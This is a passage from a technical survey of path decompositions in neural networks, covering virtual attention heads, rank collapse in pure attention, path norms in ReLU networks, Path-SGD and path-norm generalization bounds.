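Large terms can also add up to a small total if they cancel. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) found that, in an image-classifying transformer, paths through a head in each of two chosen blocks had a small net contribution because positive and negative parts of similar size cancelled. Removing all the virtual heads at once shows whether many small terms add up to something important, but it would not detect large virtual heads that offset each other.

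Averaging over a text can hide effects in a similar way. A virtual head that attends to the subject of the previous clause, for example, would help only at certain tokens. If the virtual heads lowered the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand, the average would fall by only 0.002 nats. They could also lower the loss on some tokens and raise it equally on others. The runs already produce a loss for every token, so checking for these effects would take little extra work.

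The large effects should also be interpreted with care. The direct path is trained alongside the heads, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as filling in word-pair statistics that the other terms miss. On its own, it probably predicts worse than a trained zero-layer model. Some of the improvement from adding the single heads may therefore come from making the direct path more useful.

*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) measured a comparable problem in a recursive language model, which applies blocks repeatedly. Using only the first of eight iterations raised the loss by 1.4251 nats. Repeating that first iteration, which restores the number of block applications without adding any distinct computation, recovered 0.6831 nats (47.9%) of that increase. Cutting depth is different from cutting paths, but both give the output layer a stream that it never received in training.

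### Later models and deeper networks

Elhage and colleagues thought that virtual heads might well be more important in larger models. Later work seems to have borrowed parts of their procedure more often than it has repeated the order-by-order measurement. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) removes selected heads while keeping the recorded attention patterns, a method it calls pattern-preserving ablation. Setting the heads' outputs to zero and letting later patterns change gave similar results, which suggests that these heads had little influence on later attention in the behaviour under study. For a previous-token head that supports induction, the two methods should give very different results. Pattern-preserving ablation removes a head's single-head term together with all its virtual heads, so it doesn't measure the importance of each order separately.

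*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores heads in language models by their direct path to the logits and ignores what later layers do with their outputs. This differs from stopping the expansion at order one, because a head's output already includes the effects of earlier layers. The score is biased for early-layer heads, whose outputs pass through more later layers. The paper addresses this with a variant based on the tuned lens, a learned approximation of what the remaining layers do to the residual stream. It also notes that the final normalization prevents the contributions of separate heads from adding up exactly.

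MLP layers cause a more basic difficulty. One can save and replace their outputs in the same way, and with L blocks, run L still reproduces the full output, but the differences between runs are no longer path terms. In the earlier ReLU example, where x is 1 and a multiplies by −2, the runs give 1, then 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, then 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. The last run changes the output by −1, although b(a(x)) is 0. The change is b(x + a(x)) − b(x), which depends on x and a(x) together.

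Researchers had compared short and long paths in image networks well before 2021. Veit and colleagues calculated that in a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, over 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. They then estimated how much of the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights during training, comes from paths of each length. After an ordinary forward pass, they sent the gradient back along randomly chosen single paths, measured its size at the input, and multiplied the average for each length by the number of paths of that length. The gradient along a single path shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks in the path, and most of the total gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

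This calculation adds up the sizes of gradients that may partly cancel, so it gives only an upper limit for each path length. It also measures the training signal, and a path with little gradient could still contribute to the output. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) cites a further finding by Veit and colleagues that a network trained with only the shorter paths performs about as well as the full one. This shows that a network can learn to do without long paths, whereas Elhage and colleagues tested whether a model trained with all its paths depends on the longer ones.

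For attention networks deeper than two layers, the closest experiment is in *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021), the paper by Dong and colleagues that derived the path structure earlier. They tested trained six-layer networks using paths of one length at a time, and on all three tasks accuracy fell as path length increased.

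## Deep attention-only networks: how fast paths multiply and which ones matter

A two-layer model has few enough paths to list, but the number grows exponentially with depth. Take a model with L layers of H heads each. There are C(L, k) = L!/(k!(L − k)!) ways to choose the k layers that a path of order k doesn't skip and H ways to choose a head in each of them, so the number of paths of order k is

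C(L, k) · Hᵏ

Each layer gives a path 1 + H options, which makes (1 + H)ᴸ paths in all. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the size of GPT-2 small without its MLPs, has these counts:

| Order | Number of paths | Share of all paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 144 | |
| 2 | 9,504 | |
| 10 | 4.1 × 10¹² | 18% |
| 11 | 8.9 × 10¹² | 38% |
| 12 | 8.9 × 10¹² | 38% |
| All orders | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 100% |

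Fewer than one in a billion paths have order two or less. An analyst who stops at order two therefore leaves out nearly every path, and needs to know how much those paths contribute to the output.

Adding one MLP to each layer doubles the options there, for a total of 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths. The count grows further if we also track which token positions each path visits. If tokens attend only to themselves and earlier ones, a path of order k that ends at position n can visit positions in C(n + k − 1, k) ways. At GPT-2's last position, 1,024, this splits each single-head path into 1,024 routes and each second-order path into 524,800, so the 9,504 second-order paths become about 5 billion routes.

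### Why pure attention makes all tokens alike

Yihe Dong, Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and Andreas Loukas derived the path count in March 2021, in *Attention is Not All You Need*. They write the tokens of a text as the rows of a matrix X and start with pure attention, meaning a network without skip connections or MLPs. Every path then has order L, and apart from biases the output is

Σ (P_L ⋯ P_1) X (W_1 ⋯ W_L)

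The sum runs over all Hᴸ ways of choosing one head per layer. P_l is the attention pattern of the head chosen in layer l, and W_l is its OV matrix, written for row vectors. The weights in each row of a pattern add up to one, as do those in each row of a product of patterns. Each path term is therefore a weighted average of the token vectors, multiplied by a matrix that doesn't depend on the text. The biases add the same vector at every position, so together they contribute one extra term, regardless of the network's depth.

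Averaging makes vectors more alike. To measure how different they still are, Dong and colleagues subtract from every row of X the single vector that best approximates them all. Call what remains the spread, R. (Their own name for it is the residual, which has nothing to do with the residual stream.) If R is zero, all the rows are the same, the matrix has rank one, and the network can no longer tell one position from another. They prove that pure attention approaches this state very quickly:

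‖R_out‖ ≤ c^((3ᴸ − 1)/2) · ‖R_in‖^(3ᴸ), where c = 4βH/√d

Here β is an upper limit on the size of each head's weights, and d is the dimension of its queries and keys. The exponent 3ᴸ grows exponentially with depth, so the convergence is doubly exponential.

The 3 comes from what happens in a single layer. Write each token vector as x + r_i, where x is the shared part and r_i is the token's own row of R. Leaving out biases, the score between positions i and j is then the sum of four products:

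xᵀWx + r_iᵀWx + xᵀWr_j + r_iᵀWr_j

The first two terms don't depend on j, so they cancel in the softmax. The third is the same for every i, so by itself it would give every position the same attention pattern and therefore the same average. Only the fourth makes the patterns differ, and it contains two factors of R. The output differs between positions only when these different patterns act on different vectors, which adds a third factor of R. The spread after one layer is therefore at most c‖R‖³.

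With c = 1 and an initial spread of 0.5, the limit falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 10⁻⁸ after three. Halving the spread each layer would leave 0.06 after three. The limit shrinks only if c‖R‖² is less than one at the start, but Dong and colleagues observed collapse in many networks that don't meet this condition.

They say in their abstract that they use the path decomposition to prove this result, but the proof in their appendix never sums over the Hᴸ paths. It bounds a whole layer at a time, adding up its heads, and then chains the bounds across the layers. The paths instead offer a way to interpret the result. Their number grows exponentially with depth, but each one loses its spread doubly exponentially, so adding more paths can't make up for the loss.

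### How skip connections prevent the collapse

Skip connections bring back the lower-order paths, including the direct path, which carries X to the output with its spread intact. Dong and colleagues prove that infinitely many weight settings then keep the spread from shrinking at any depth. Their example sets every value matrix to zero, so the heads output zero. This shows that collapse is no longer inevitable, but not that a network with working heads avoids it. They left a tight lower bound on the spread as an open problem.

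Their experiments suggest that the skip connections matter in practice. They ran three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. Removing the skip connections made the spread collapse rapidly in all three, before and after training. The MLPs didn't seem to slow the collapse, but their inputs were very unlike those in training, and the researchers expect that retraining would have helped. *Force without transmission* (2026) describes small transformers whose rank collapsed when the experimenters weakened the skip connections and could recover when they restored them.

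*Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) reports that transformers without normalization can collapse even with skip connections, and credits the finding to *Signal Propagation in Transformers* by Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022). Multiplying each layer's output by 1/√L before adding it to the stream reduces the problem. Noci and colleagues also found that collapse at initialization makes the gradients of the queries and keys vanish, which hinders training. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) gives conditions on the strength of the skip connection that are sufficient to rule out collapse at a finite depth. But if the heads are weakened too much, the tokens stay distinct only because the layers hardly change them.

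The original theorem also doesn't cover GPT-style models, because its proof requires every token to attend to every other. In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) proved that pure attention still collapses when tokens attend only to themselves and earlier ones. It is enough that every token can attend to the first one, directly or through others. The rate they prove is exponential rather than doubly exponential, and it is slower when each token attends only to its neighbours. *Mind the Gap* (2024) finds that in randomly initialized networks, a long context causes a separate collapse within a single layer, which speeds up the collapse across layers.

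The doubly exponential rate doesn't depend on the softmax. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, derived the same rate for attention patterns whose rows and columns each sum to one, although these preserved rank better than ordinary attention.

Dong and colleagues originally argued that layer normalization plays no role in rank collapse, because rescaling can't raise the rank of a matrix. Wu and colleagues refuted this by constructing value matrices with which normalized attention can settle at any rank from one to full, though with orthogonal value matrices the tokens still converge. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) argues that normalization leaves the exact rank unchanged. The two results are compatible because collapse means that a matrix approaches rank one, which it can do while its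 exact rank stays the same at every finite depth.

### Do long paths carry information?

Dong and colleagues infer from their theorem that a network with skip connections relies mainly on short paths. This inference is less secure than the theorem, which assumes no skip connections. In a full network, the attention patterns along a path are computed from the whole residual stream, so the path isn't equivalent to a separate network with one head per layer. If skip connections keep the tokens in that stream distinct, later heads can still attend differently at different positions, and the argument for the third power no longer applies to long paths.

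A product of many attention patterns still tends to blend tokens together, but how fast depends on the heads. Twelve previous-token heads in a row would move information forward twelve positions with hardly any blending. Even a path that has collapsed completely adds a vector to the output. The vector is the same at every position, so it can't help tell positions apart, but it could still carry information about the text as a whole.

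In the test of six-layer networks mentioned earlier, Dong and colleagues took a random sample of paths of each length and made predictions from that sample's normalized sum alone.

| Task | Heads per layer | All paths | Order-one paths | Accuracy of order-one paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize random binary labels for the tokens of 500 sentences | 2 | 729 | 12 | above 0.8 |
| Sort eight letters alphabetically | 2 | 729 | 12 | above 0.6 |
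| Find which of ten points lie on their convex hull | 3 | 4,096 | 18 | above 0.65 |

Long paths did little better than guessing. The direct path was useless too, probably because it can't combine information from different tokens. On the convex hull task, the gap between short and long paths was smaller, and the accuracy of long paths varied more between samples. The advantage of short paths resembles Veit and colleagues' 2016 result on gradients in image networks.

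These results are weaker evidence that the network could do without the long paths, because those paths might correct errors in the shorter ones even if they predict nothing on their own. Normalizing the sum also removes information about how large the long paths are. Removing all paths above a given order from the full sum, as Elhage and colleagues did in their two-layer model, would test more directly whether the network needs them.

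Dong and colleagues also suggest that models with mostly long paths are less efficient. They note that much smaller models perform about as well as GPT-3, which has the largest share of long paths of the models they compared, while compact models such as DistilBERT have a more even mix of path lengths. But this mix depends only on the number of layers and heads, not on what the model has learned. Any deep model with many heads has mostly long paths, so the comparison can't separate the effect of path length from that of size.

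### A theory of how paths combine

Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory*, constructed a case in which a path predicts nothing alone but still improves the whole. Their theory concerns how a network learns to weight its paths. To make it solvable, they simplify the transformer in several ways:

- The network has no MLPs and no skip connections, so every path has order L.
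- Every head computes its attention pattern from the original input, even in later layers.
- The query and key weights are fixed in advance, and the theory describes only the learning of the value matrices, the input projection and the final readout.

For given attention patterns, the output is an exact sum over Hᴸ paths. Each path averages the input tokens according to its heads' patterns, then multiplies the result by its effective weights, which are the product of the readout and the value matrices along the path. Paths that share a head share its value matrix, and the number of matrices grows only linearly with depth, so training can't adjust each path independently.

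The theory doesn't follow training step by step. It considers all settings of the weights, favouring those that fit P training examples and have small values, and calculates the average prediction. The calculation becomes exact as P and the network's width N go to infinity with a fixed ratio between them. The average prediction for a new input is a combination of the training labels, weighted using a kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs:

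K(x, x′) = (1/Hᴸ) Σ_π Σ_π′ U_ππ′ C_ππ′(x, x′)

C_ππ′ compares x as averaged along path π with x′ as averaged along path π′. The weight of that pair of paths, U_ππ′, is the average dot product of their effective weights, divided by N. A network with two layers of four heads has 16 paths and therefore 256 pairs. Because U is symmetric, only 136 of the pair weights are independent.

If the network is infinitely wide compared with the number of examples, learning has no effect on U. Each path paired with itself gets the same weight, and pairs of different paths get zero weight. At finite width, U is a compromise between this uniform solution and one that aligns the kernel with the training labels. The label-aligned solution has more influence when P/N, the ratio of examples to width, is larger. The network can then increase the effective weights of useful paths, reduce those of harmful ones,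 and make the weights of two paths correlated or opposed.

Tiberi and colleagues illustrate this with two layers of two heads, which gives four paths. The task is to tell whether a noisy sequence switches between two hidden states with probability 0.3 or 0.7 per step. They designed one path to solve it, and that path alone was about 94% accurate. The other three each used at least one head with random queries and keys, and were at chance (50%) on their own. Two of these made the network worse when combined with the good path, but the third made it better by helping cancel noise. At a width of 10, the network suppressed the two harmful paths and gave the good and noise-cancelling paths opposed weights. At a width of 1,000, close to the infinite-width limit, it did not suppress the harmful paths and performed worse than the good path alone.

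So a path's accuracy in isolation, which Dong and colleagues measured for long paths, isn't a reliable guide to its value in the sum. The experiment also shows that extra paths can do harm if learning doesn't weight them well.

In a second experiment, a network with two layers of four heads was trained to match an image to one of two labelled images from different classes. The researchers trained all its weights, including the queries and keys, by ordinary gradient descent. The theory doesn't cover this kind of training, but the resulting path weights had roughly the pattern it predicted. Most of the correlation was between paths that shared a first-layer head, and paths through two of the four first-layer heads had consistently larger weights.

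They then scored each head by summing the absolute values of U over all pairs of paths through it. This score comes from the theory, not from measuring the head's contribution to the output. Removing the two lowest-scoring heads without retraining cut the number of parameters by 25%. It removed eight of the 16 paths if the heads were in the same layer, or seven if they were in different layers. Accuracy barely fell on new classes from the training dataset and improved on a different set of images. The same 25% reduction was possible in a larger model with eight heads per layer.

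The simplifications limit how much we can learn from this about real transformers. The theory leaves out skip connections, so we can't use it to compare short paths with long ones. And because heads compute their attention patterns from the original input, an early head can't affect where a later one attends, which rules out the two-layer induction circuit.

More recent theories include some of what is missing. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a model with linear attention learns its attention pattern. As the training set grows, the model first ignores the context, then attends to all of it equally, and then develops a copying head. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* analyses a two-layer attention-only model with four paths, but finds that two parameters dominate the learning of a form of induction. One controls how much the first layer attends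 to the previous position, and the other controls how the second layer reads the first layer's output.

### From the number of paths to their total

A large number of paths can together contribute little. In a model with 12 heads and an MLP in each layer, deleting one layer removes 25 of every 26 routes. Yet *Cutting the Skip* (2025) cites evidence that many of the deeper layers in trained transformers can be removed with little loss. The 96% of routes that pass through such a layer must therefore have a combined effect that matters little to the model's performance.

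The total size of a group of paths depends on how many there are, how large each one is, and how closely their directions align. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) estimates path size and alignment for stacks of feedforward blocks with random initial weights. It expands the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input. The Jacobian splits exactly into paths even though the blocks are nonlinear, because each block's derivative is a matrix. Going through a block instead of around it multiplies a path's size by some ratio r. Paths through different blocks point in almost unrelated directions, so the total size of a group grows only with the square root of the number of paths. The paths through k of L blocks therefore have a total size of about √C(L, k) · rᵏ relative to the direct path.

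Suppose there are 48 blocks and r is 1/√48, following the 1/√L scaling that several theories support. The most common paths go through 24 blocks. There are 3.2 × 10¹³ of them, but their sum is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the size of the direct path. With r = 1, their sum would be over five million times the size of the direct path.

In real networks r can also change with depth. Most current models normalize the input to each block but not the stream itself, so the stream grows from layer to layer and each new block changes it relatively less. Everett finds that short paths then dominate even without deliberate scaling. The original transformer normalized the stream after every addition, which keeps r constant. At a depth of 384 blocks, the accumulated output of the blocks was 14 times the size of the direct path with the original design and 2.4 times with the current one. These networks had no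 attention, but Everett also checked the assumptions behind her estimate on two sizes of GPT-2, before and after training.

The same reasoning can be applied to the model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Suppose, for illustration, that each additional head reduces a path to a tenth of its size, and that the direct path has size 1:

| Order | Number of paths | Total if all point the same way | Total if directions are unrelated |
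|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 9,504 | 95 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10⁹ | 2,800 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 8.9 × 10¹² | 8.9 | 0.000003 |

Leaving out paths above order two loses little if the paths' directions are unrelated, but almost everything if training has aligned them, even though each path of order six is only a millionth the size of the direct path. In any row with more than one path, paths with opposite signs could cancel to zero.

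## ReLU networks as sums over active paths

The exact expansions so far leave out MLP layers because they are nonlinear. The ReLU is easier to handle than most nonlinear functions because it multiplies its input by either one or zero, and it is linear once that multiplier is fixed. Fixing each multiplier at its value for a given input therefore removes the nonlinearity from a ReLU network, just as freezing the attention patterns removes it from an attention-only model.

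### Deriving the identity

Here the nodes of the computation graph are single neurons and the edges are single weights, a finer division than heads and layers. A hidden neuron v with bias b_v takes in the values of earlier neurons u through weights w_uv:

v(x) = ReLU(b_v + Σ_u w_uv u(x))

Let a_v(x) be 1 if the sum in brackets is positive, in which case the neuron is active, and 0 otherwise. Then

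v(x) = a_v(x) (b_v + Σ_u w_uv u(x))

Each u(x) has the same form, so we can substitute its formula and multiply out, and repeat this until only inputs and biases remain. The output y is then a sum over paths p:

y(x) = Σ_p a_p(x) x_p Φ_p

Φ_p is the product of the weights along the path, and x_p is the value of the input where the path starts. The factor a_p(x) is 1 if every neuron on the path is active and 0 otherwise. A bias acts like a weight from an extra input that always equals 1. Each bias therefore adds paths that start at its neuron, with x_p = 1 and the bias as the first factor of Φ_p.

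*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) proves this by induction over the neurons, ordered so that each comes after all those that feed into it. The formula holds for an input, whose only path contains no weights. If it holds for every neuron that feeds into a neuron v, it also holds for v, because each path to v either starts there with the bias or extends exactly one earlier path by one edge. Skip connections need no special treatment, since they are only extra edges. The formula also covers max-pooling, which outputs the largest of its inputs, if a path through it counts as active only when it arrives by the largest input.

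The set of active paths changes with the input, but the sum is exact for every input because the values of a_v come from that input's forward pass. All inputs that activate the same neurons have the same linear function plus a constant. When a small change in the input switches a neuron on or off, all the paths through it enter or leave the sum together. The neuron's total input is zero at that point, so the contributions of these paths cancel and the output doesn't jump.

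### Four paths through two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = 2h₁ + h₂

At x = (1, 2), h₁ is ReLU(−1) = 0 and h₂ is 3, so y = 3. At x = (2, 1), both neurons are active and y = 5.

| Path | Φ_p | Contribution at (1, 2) | Contribution at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → y | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 (inactive) | 4 |
| x₂ → h₁ → y | −1 × 2 = −2 | 0 (inactive) | −2 |
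| x₁ → h₂ → y | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ → h₂ → y | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 3 | 5 |

The products in the second column never change. Only the starting values and the active set do.

Like a sum over frozen attention patterns, this sum treats the switches as fixed. At (1, 2), the path from x₂ through h₁ contributes nothing, even though x₂ makes h₁ inactive. Deleting the path's term from the sum leaves the output at 3, but if we delete the edge from x₂ to h₁ and run the network again, h₁ becomes 1 and the output rises to 5.

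### The path norm

The path norm is the sum of |Φ_p| over all paths, active or not. In the example it is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6. It depends only on the weights, and researchers have used it to measure how complex a network is.

Networks of practical size have too many paths to list. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, put the number at about 10⁵³ for ResNet18, a standard image classifier with about 12 million weights. But a single forward pass gives the norm if every weight and bias is replaced by its absolute value and every input is set to one. No negative numbers remain, so every path with a nonzero product is active, and by the identity the output is the sum of |Φ_p|. In the example, h₁ = 1 + 1 = 2, h₂ = 1 + 1 = 2 and y = 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. If the network has several outputs, the norm is their sum.

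Gonon and colleagues point out that this shortcut fails for networks with max-pooling, which passes on only its largest input and so drops the other paths. Replacing the maximum with a sum during this one pass fixes the problem. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) report in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* that the calculation took 15 milliseconds for ResNet18 on a graphics processor.

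Suppose we multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by some c > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by c. The network's function stays the same, since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). The path norm, which is the sum of the absolute values |Φ_p|, also stays the same, because no Φ_p changes. A path that misses the neuron uses none of the rescaled weights. A path that passes through it uses one incoming weight and one outgoing weight, so the factors c and 1/c cancel. They also cancel for a path that starts at the neuron, where the bias takes the place of the incoming weight.

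Many measures of a network's size lack this property. One common measure takes the largest sum of absolute incoming weights to any neuron in each layer and multiplies these sums across layers. In the example, this product starts at 2 × 3 = 6, the same as the path norm. Multiplying the incoming weights of h₁ by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises the product to 20 × 1.2 = 24 without changing the function. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) introduced the path norm as a regularizer, a quantity to keep small during training. For layered networks, the path norm equals the smallest value that this product can reach under any rescaling.

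Some path products determine others. A neuron with two incoming and two outgoing weights lies on four paths, but any three nonzero products determine the fourth. *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (2018) uses this redundancy to bound a network's complexity from a smaller set of basis paths.

### Training with path products

Rescaling affects gradient descent even though it doesn't change the network's function. If an active neuron has incoming weight v and outgoing weight u, the path product is uv. A small gradient step changes u in proportion to v, and v in proportion to u, so the product changes in proportion to u² + v². This factor is 2 when u = v = 1 and about 100 when u = 0.1 and v = 10, although the network computes the same function in both cases. A step size that suits the first case may therefore be far too large for the second. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature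 Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) also notes that rescaling a neuron changes the relative learning speeds of its incoming and outgoing weights.

Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, designed an update that removes this dependence. Ordinary gradient descent looks for the best reduction in loss for a given change in the weights, while Path-SGD measures the change in the path products instead. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they solve for each weight with the others held fixed. In the version they tested, this means dividing the gradient for each weight e by

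γ(e) = Σ over paths through e of (product of the other weights on the path)²

If a rescaling multiplies e by c, the gradient shrinks by a factor of c and γ(e) by a factor of c². The step therefore grows by a factor of c, just as the weight does. In the example with u and v, the factor is now 2 for both versions. Computing γ for every weight requires one forward and one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as adding one training example to each batch.

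They compared Path-SGD with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and AdaGrad on four image datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons. To create an unbalanced start, they picked a hidden neuron at random 2,000 times and rescaled it each time by ten times a random factor. SGD and AdaGrad then did so badly that many of their curves fell outside the plots, while Path-SGD's curves matched those from the balanced start, as the proof requires. The balanced start is the fairer comparison, because nobody would choose the unbalanced one. With the balanced start, Path-SGD often reached the same loss sooner and sometimes ended with a considerably lower test error, but SGD generalized slightly better on CIFAR-100. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) extended the method to recurrent networks, which use the same weights at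 every time step.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) also describes a later method, G-SGD, that runs gradient descent directly on the basis paths.

Lebeurrier and colleagues rescale the network once, before training, and leave the optimizer unchanged. Their method, PathCond, chooses the rescaling that brings gradient descent on the weights as close as possible to gradient descent on the path products. An exact comparison would involve a matrix with a row for every path. They replace it with a matrix that has a row for every weight, and they need only its diagonal. The procedure takes at most about as long as one pass through the training data.

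On the image dataset CIFAR-10, fully connected networks reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer passes through the data than with the usual initialization. A convolutional network's best test accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for the baseline. The advantage shrinks at higher learning rates. It is largest when layers differ greatly in width or the initial weights are small, as the theory predicts.

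### Bounds on generalization

A generalization bound limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro derived one from the path norm through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels of +1 and −1. Take all networks with a given graph of depth d and a path norm of at most r. If the m training inputs have D entries, none larger in size than B, the Rademacher complexity is at most

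2^(d−1) · r · B · √(4 log(2D) / m)

The network's width doesn't appear in the bound, so a very wide network with a small path norm still has a guarantee. But the bound doubles with each added layer. The proof goes layer by layer, and Neyshabur and colleagues use a three-point example to show that proofs of this kind can't avoid the exponential growth. In the example, averaging functions and applying a ReLU, as a layer does, raised the complexity from 12/16 to 13/16.

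Other proof techniques gave bounds that grow more slowly with depth. *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling* (2019) replaced the exponential factor with depth to the power of 1.5. The 2023 bound by Gonon and colleagues grows only with about the square root of depth and was the first of its kind to cover skip connections, biases and pooling together. This made it possible to check the theory on networks used in practice.

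They evaluated the bound for ResNets trained on about 1.27 million images from ImageNet. For ResNet18, the bound on the expected gap in cross-entropy loss is the path norm times about 0.12. Typical losses are between 1 and 2, so the bound is useful only if the path norm is around 10 or less. A standard pretrained ResNet18 has a path norm of 1.3 × 10³⁰. The four deeper ResNets had path norms too large for the 32-bit number format used in the calculation.

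Pruning reduces the path norm, but not nearly enough. Gonon and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the network. For the first 11 rounds, test accuracy was better than the full network's, so good performance doesn't require a norm as large as the full network's. After 19 rounds the norm had fallen to about 10¹⁷, the smallest they reached, but this is still some 16 orders of magnitude too large.

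A bound that is far too high could still rank networks correctly. Gonon and colleagues cite experiments in which the path norm correlated positively with the generalization gap, while products of layer norms correlated negatively. They also cite evidence that the correlation becomes unreliable as networks get deeper. In their own experiments, the path norm showed no clear trend as the training set grew, although more data usually improves generalization.

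Recent work has made more progress on shallow networks. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the size of the incoming weights with their distance from their starting values. The resulting norm can be substantially smaller, because weights that training barely changed contribute little. *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) uses path norms to derive guarantees for shallow networks whose activations are powers of the ReLU. Neither result closes the gap for a deep network such as ResNet18. In *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) review a different approach that considers only the weight settings that training visits. They report that such bounds can be small enough to be informative.

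### What the absolute values discard

The path norm also limits how much the output can change: if no input entry changes by more than δ, the output changes by at most δ times the path norm. In the four-path example, this gives a limit of 6δ. The true limit is 4δ, which applies when both neurons are active and y = 3x₁ − x₂. The two paths from x₂ then have products of −2 and +1, which partly cancel to give a slope of −1, but their absolute values add 3 to the path norm.

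Near (1, 2), where h₁ is off and y = x₁ + x₂, the output can change by at most 2δ. Here the bound is also loose because it counts inactive paths, which is the reason Gonon and colleagues emphasize. Their bound assumes the worst case, in which the inputs activate every path at once, and they suggest that a bound based on how often paths are active could be tighter.

Cancellation alone can make the gap arbitrarily large. The network y = K·ReLU(x) − K·ReLU(x) always outputs zero, but its path norm is 2K. One remedy is to define the norm of a function as the smallest path norm of any network that computes it, as *Score-based generative models break the curse of dimensionality* (2024) does for shallow networks. A large value then means that the function can't be computed without large cancelling terms, which the paper gives as an intuitive reason to expect poor generalization. But the forward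 pass with absolute weights computes only the given network's path norm, not this minimum.

Gonon and colleagues also report that the square root of the sum of the squared path products in ResNet18 is only about 250, which gives a rough idea of how much ignoring signs could matter. If a fair coin decided the sign of every weight independently, different path products would be uncorrelated, and adding them up with their signs would typically give outputs with a combined size of about 250. Adding up their absolute values gives 1.3 × 10³⁰, so ignoring signs could account for nearly all of the excess. How much paths actually cancel in the trained network has to be measured, because training doesn't choose signs at random and convolutional networks use each weight in many places.

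One can't simply put the smaller number into the bound, because Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved that, for networks with more than two layers, limiting the sum of squared path products doesn't guarantee generalization unless one also limits the width.

The same loss of information affects pruning. Gonon and colleagues (2024) score each weight by its path magnitude, the sum of |Φ_p| over all paths through it. Removing a set of weights changes a single output by at most the sum of their scores times the larger of 1 and the largest input entry. In the example, the edge from h₁ to y scores 4 and the edge from h₂ to y scores 2, so this method would remove the edge from h₂ first. Yet when x₁ and x₂ are positive and nearly equal, the two paths through h₁ nearly cancel or are inactive, and h₂ produces almost the whole output.

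Gonon and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They pruned between 10% and 80% of the weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained. The method gave the same test accuracy as removing the smallest weights. When they randomly rescaled the neurons before pruning, pruning by path scores removed the same weights as before, but pruning by weight size removed different ones and accuracy dropped sharply.

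### MLP layers in transformers

The identity carries over to a transformer whose MLP layers use ReLU. At each token position, write the recorded switches as a diagonal matrix S of zeros and ones. The MLP layer then adds

W_out S (W_in x + b_in) + b_out

to the stream, which is linear in x apart from a constant. If we also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization, the whole model is an exact sum over paths through heads and MLP layers, with the biases as extra starting points. A model the size of GPT-2 small would have 36,864 such switches at every position.

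This fixes the split that failed in the two-block example, where x is 1, block a multiplies by −2 and block b is a ReLU. The ReLU receives 1 − 2 = −1, so it is off and both paths through it contribute zero. The four terms are 1, −2, 0 and 0, which add up to the correct output, −1. Elhage and colleagues' procedure for adding paths one order at a time also becomes exact again if every run reuses the recorded switches.

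Rescaling a ReLU neuron inside an MLP layer also leaves the transformer's function unchanged, but the generalization bounds don't carry over to transformers. Gonon and colleagues exclude attention from their framework. Their proofs rely on each path being either on or off, with a finite number of combinations, whereas attention weights vary continuously with the input. Layer normalization is another obstacle, unlike the batch normalization in ResNets, whose scaling factors are fixed after training.

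GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input z by g(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. We can record g(z) and hold it fixed, just like a ReLU's switch, and the path terms will again add up exactly to the output on that input. But several things that make the ReLU sum useful no longer hold:

- g(z) is never exactly zero or one, so no neuron is fully off and every path contributes a little.
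- The recorded value is valid only at that exact input. At z = 1, g is 0.84, but the slope of GELU is 1.08, so the frozen sum gives the wrong answer for even a tiny change in z.
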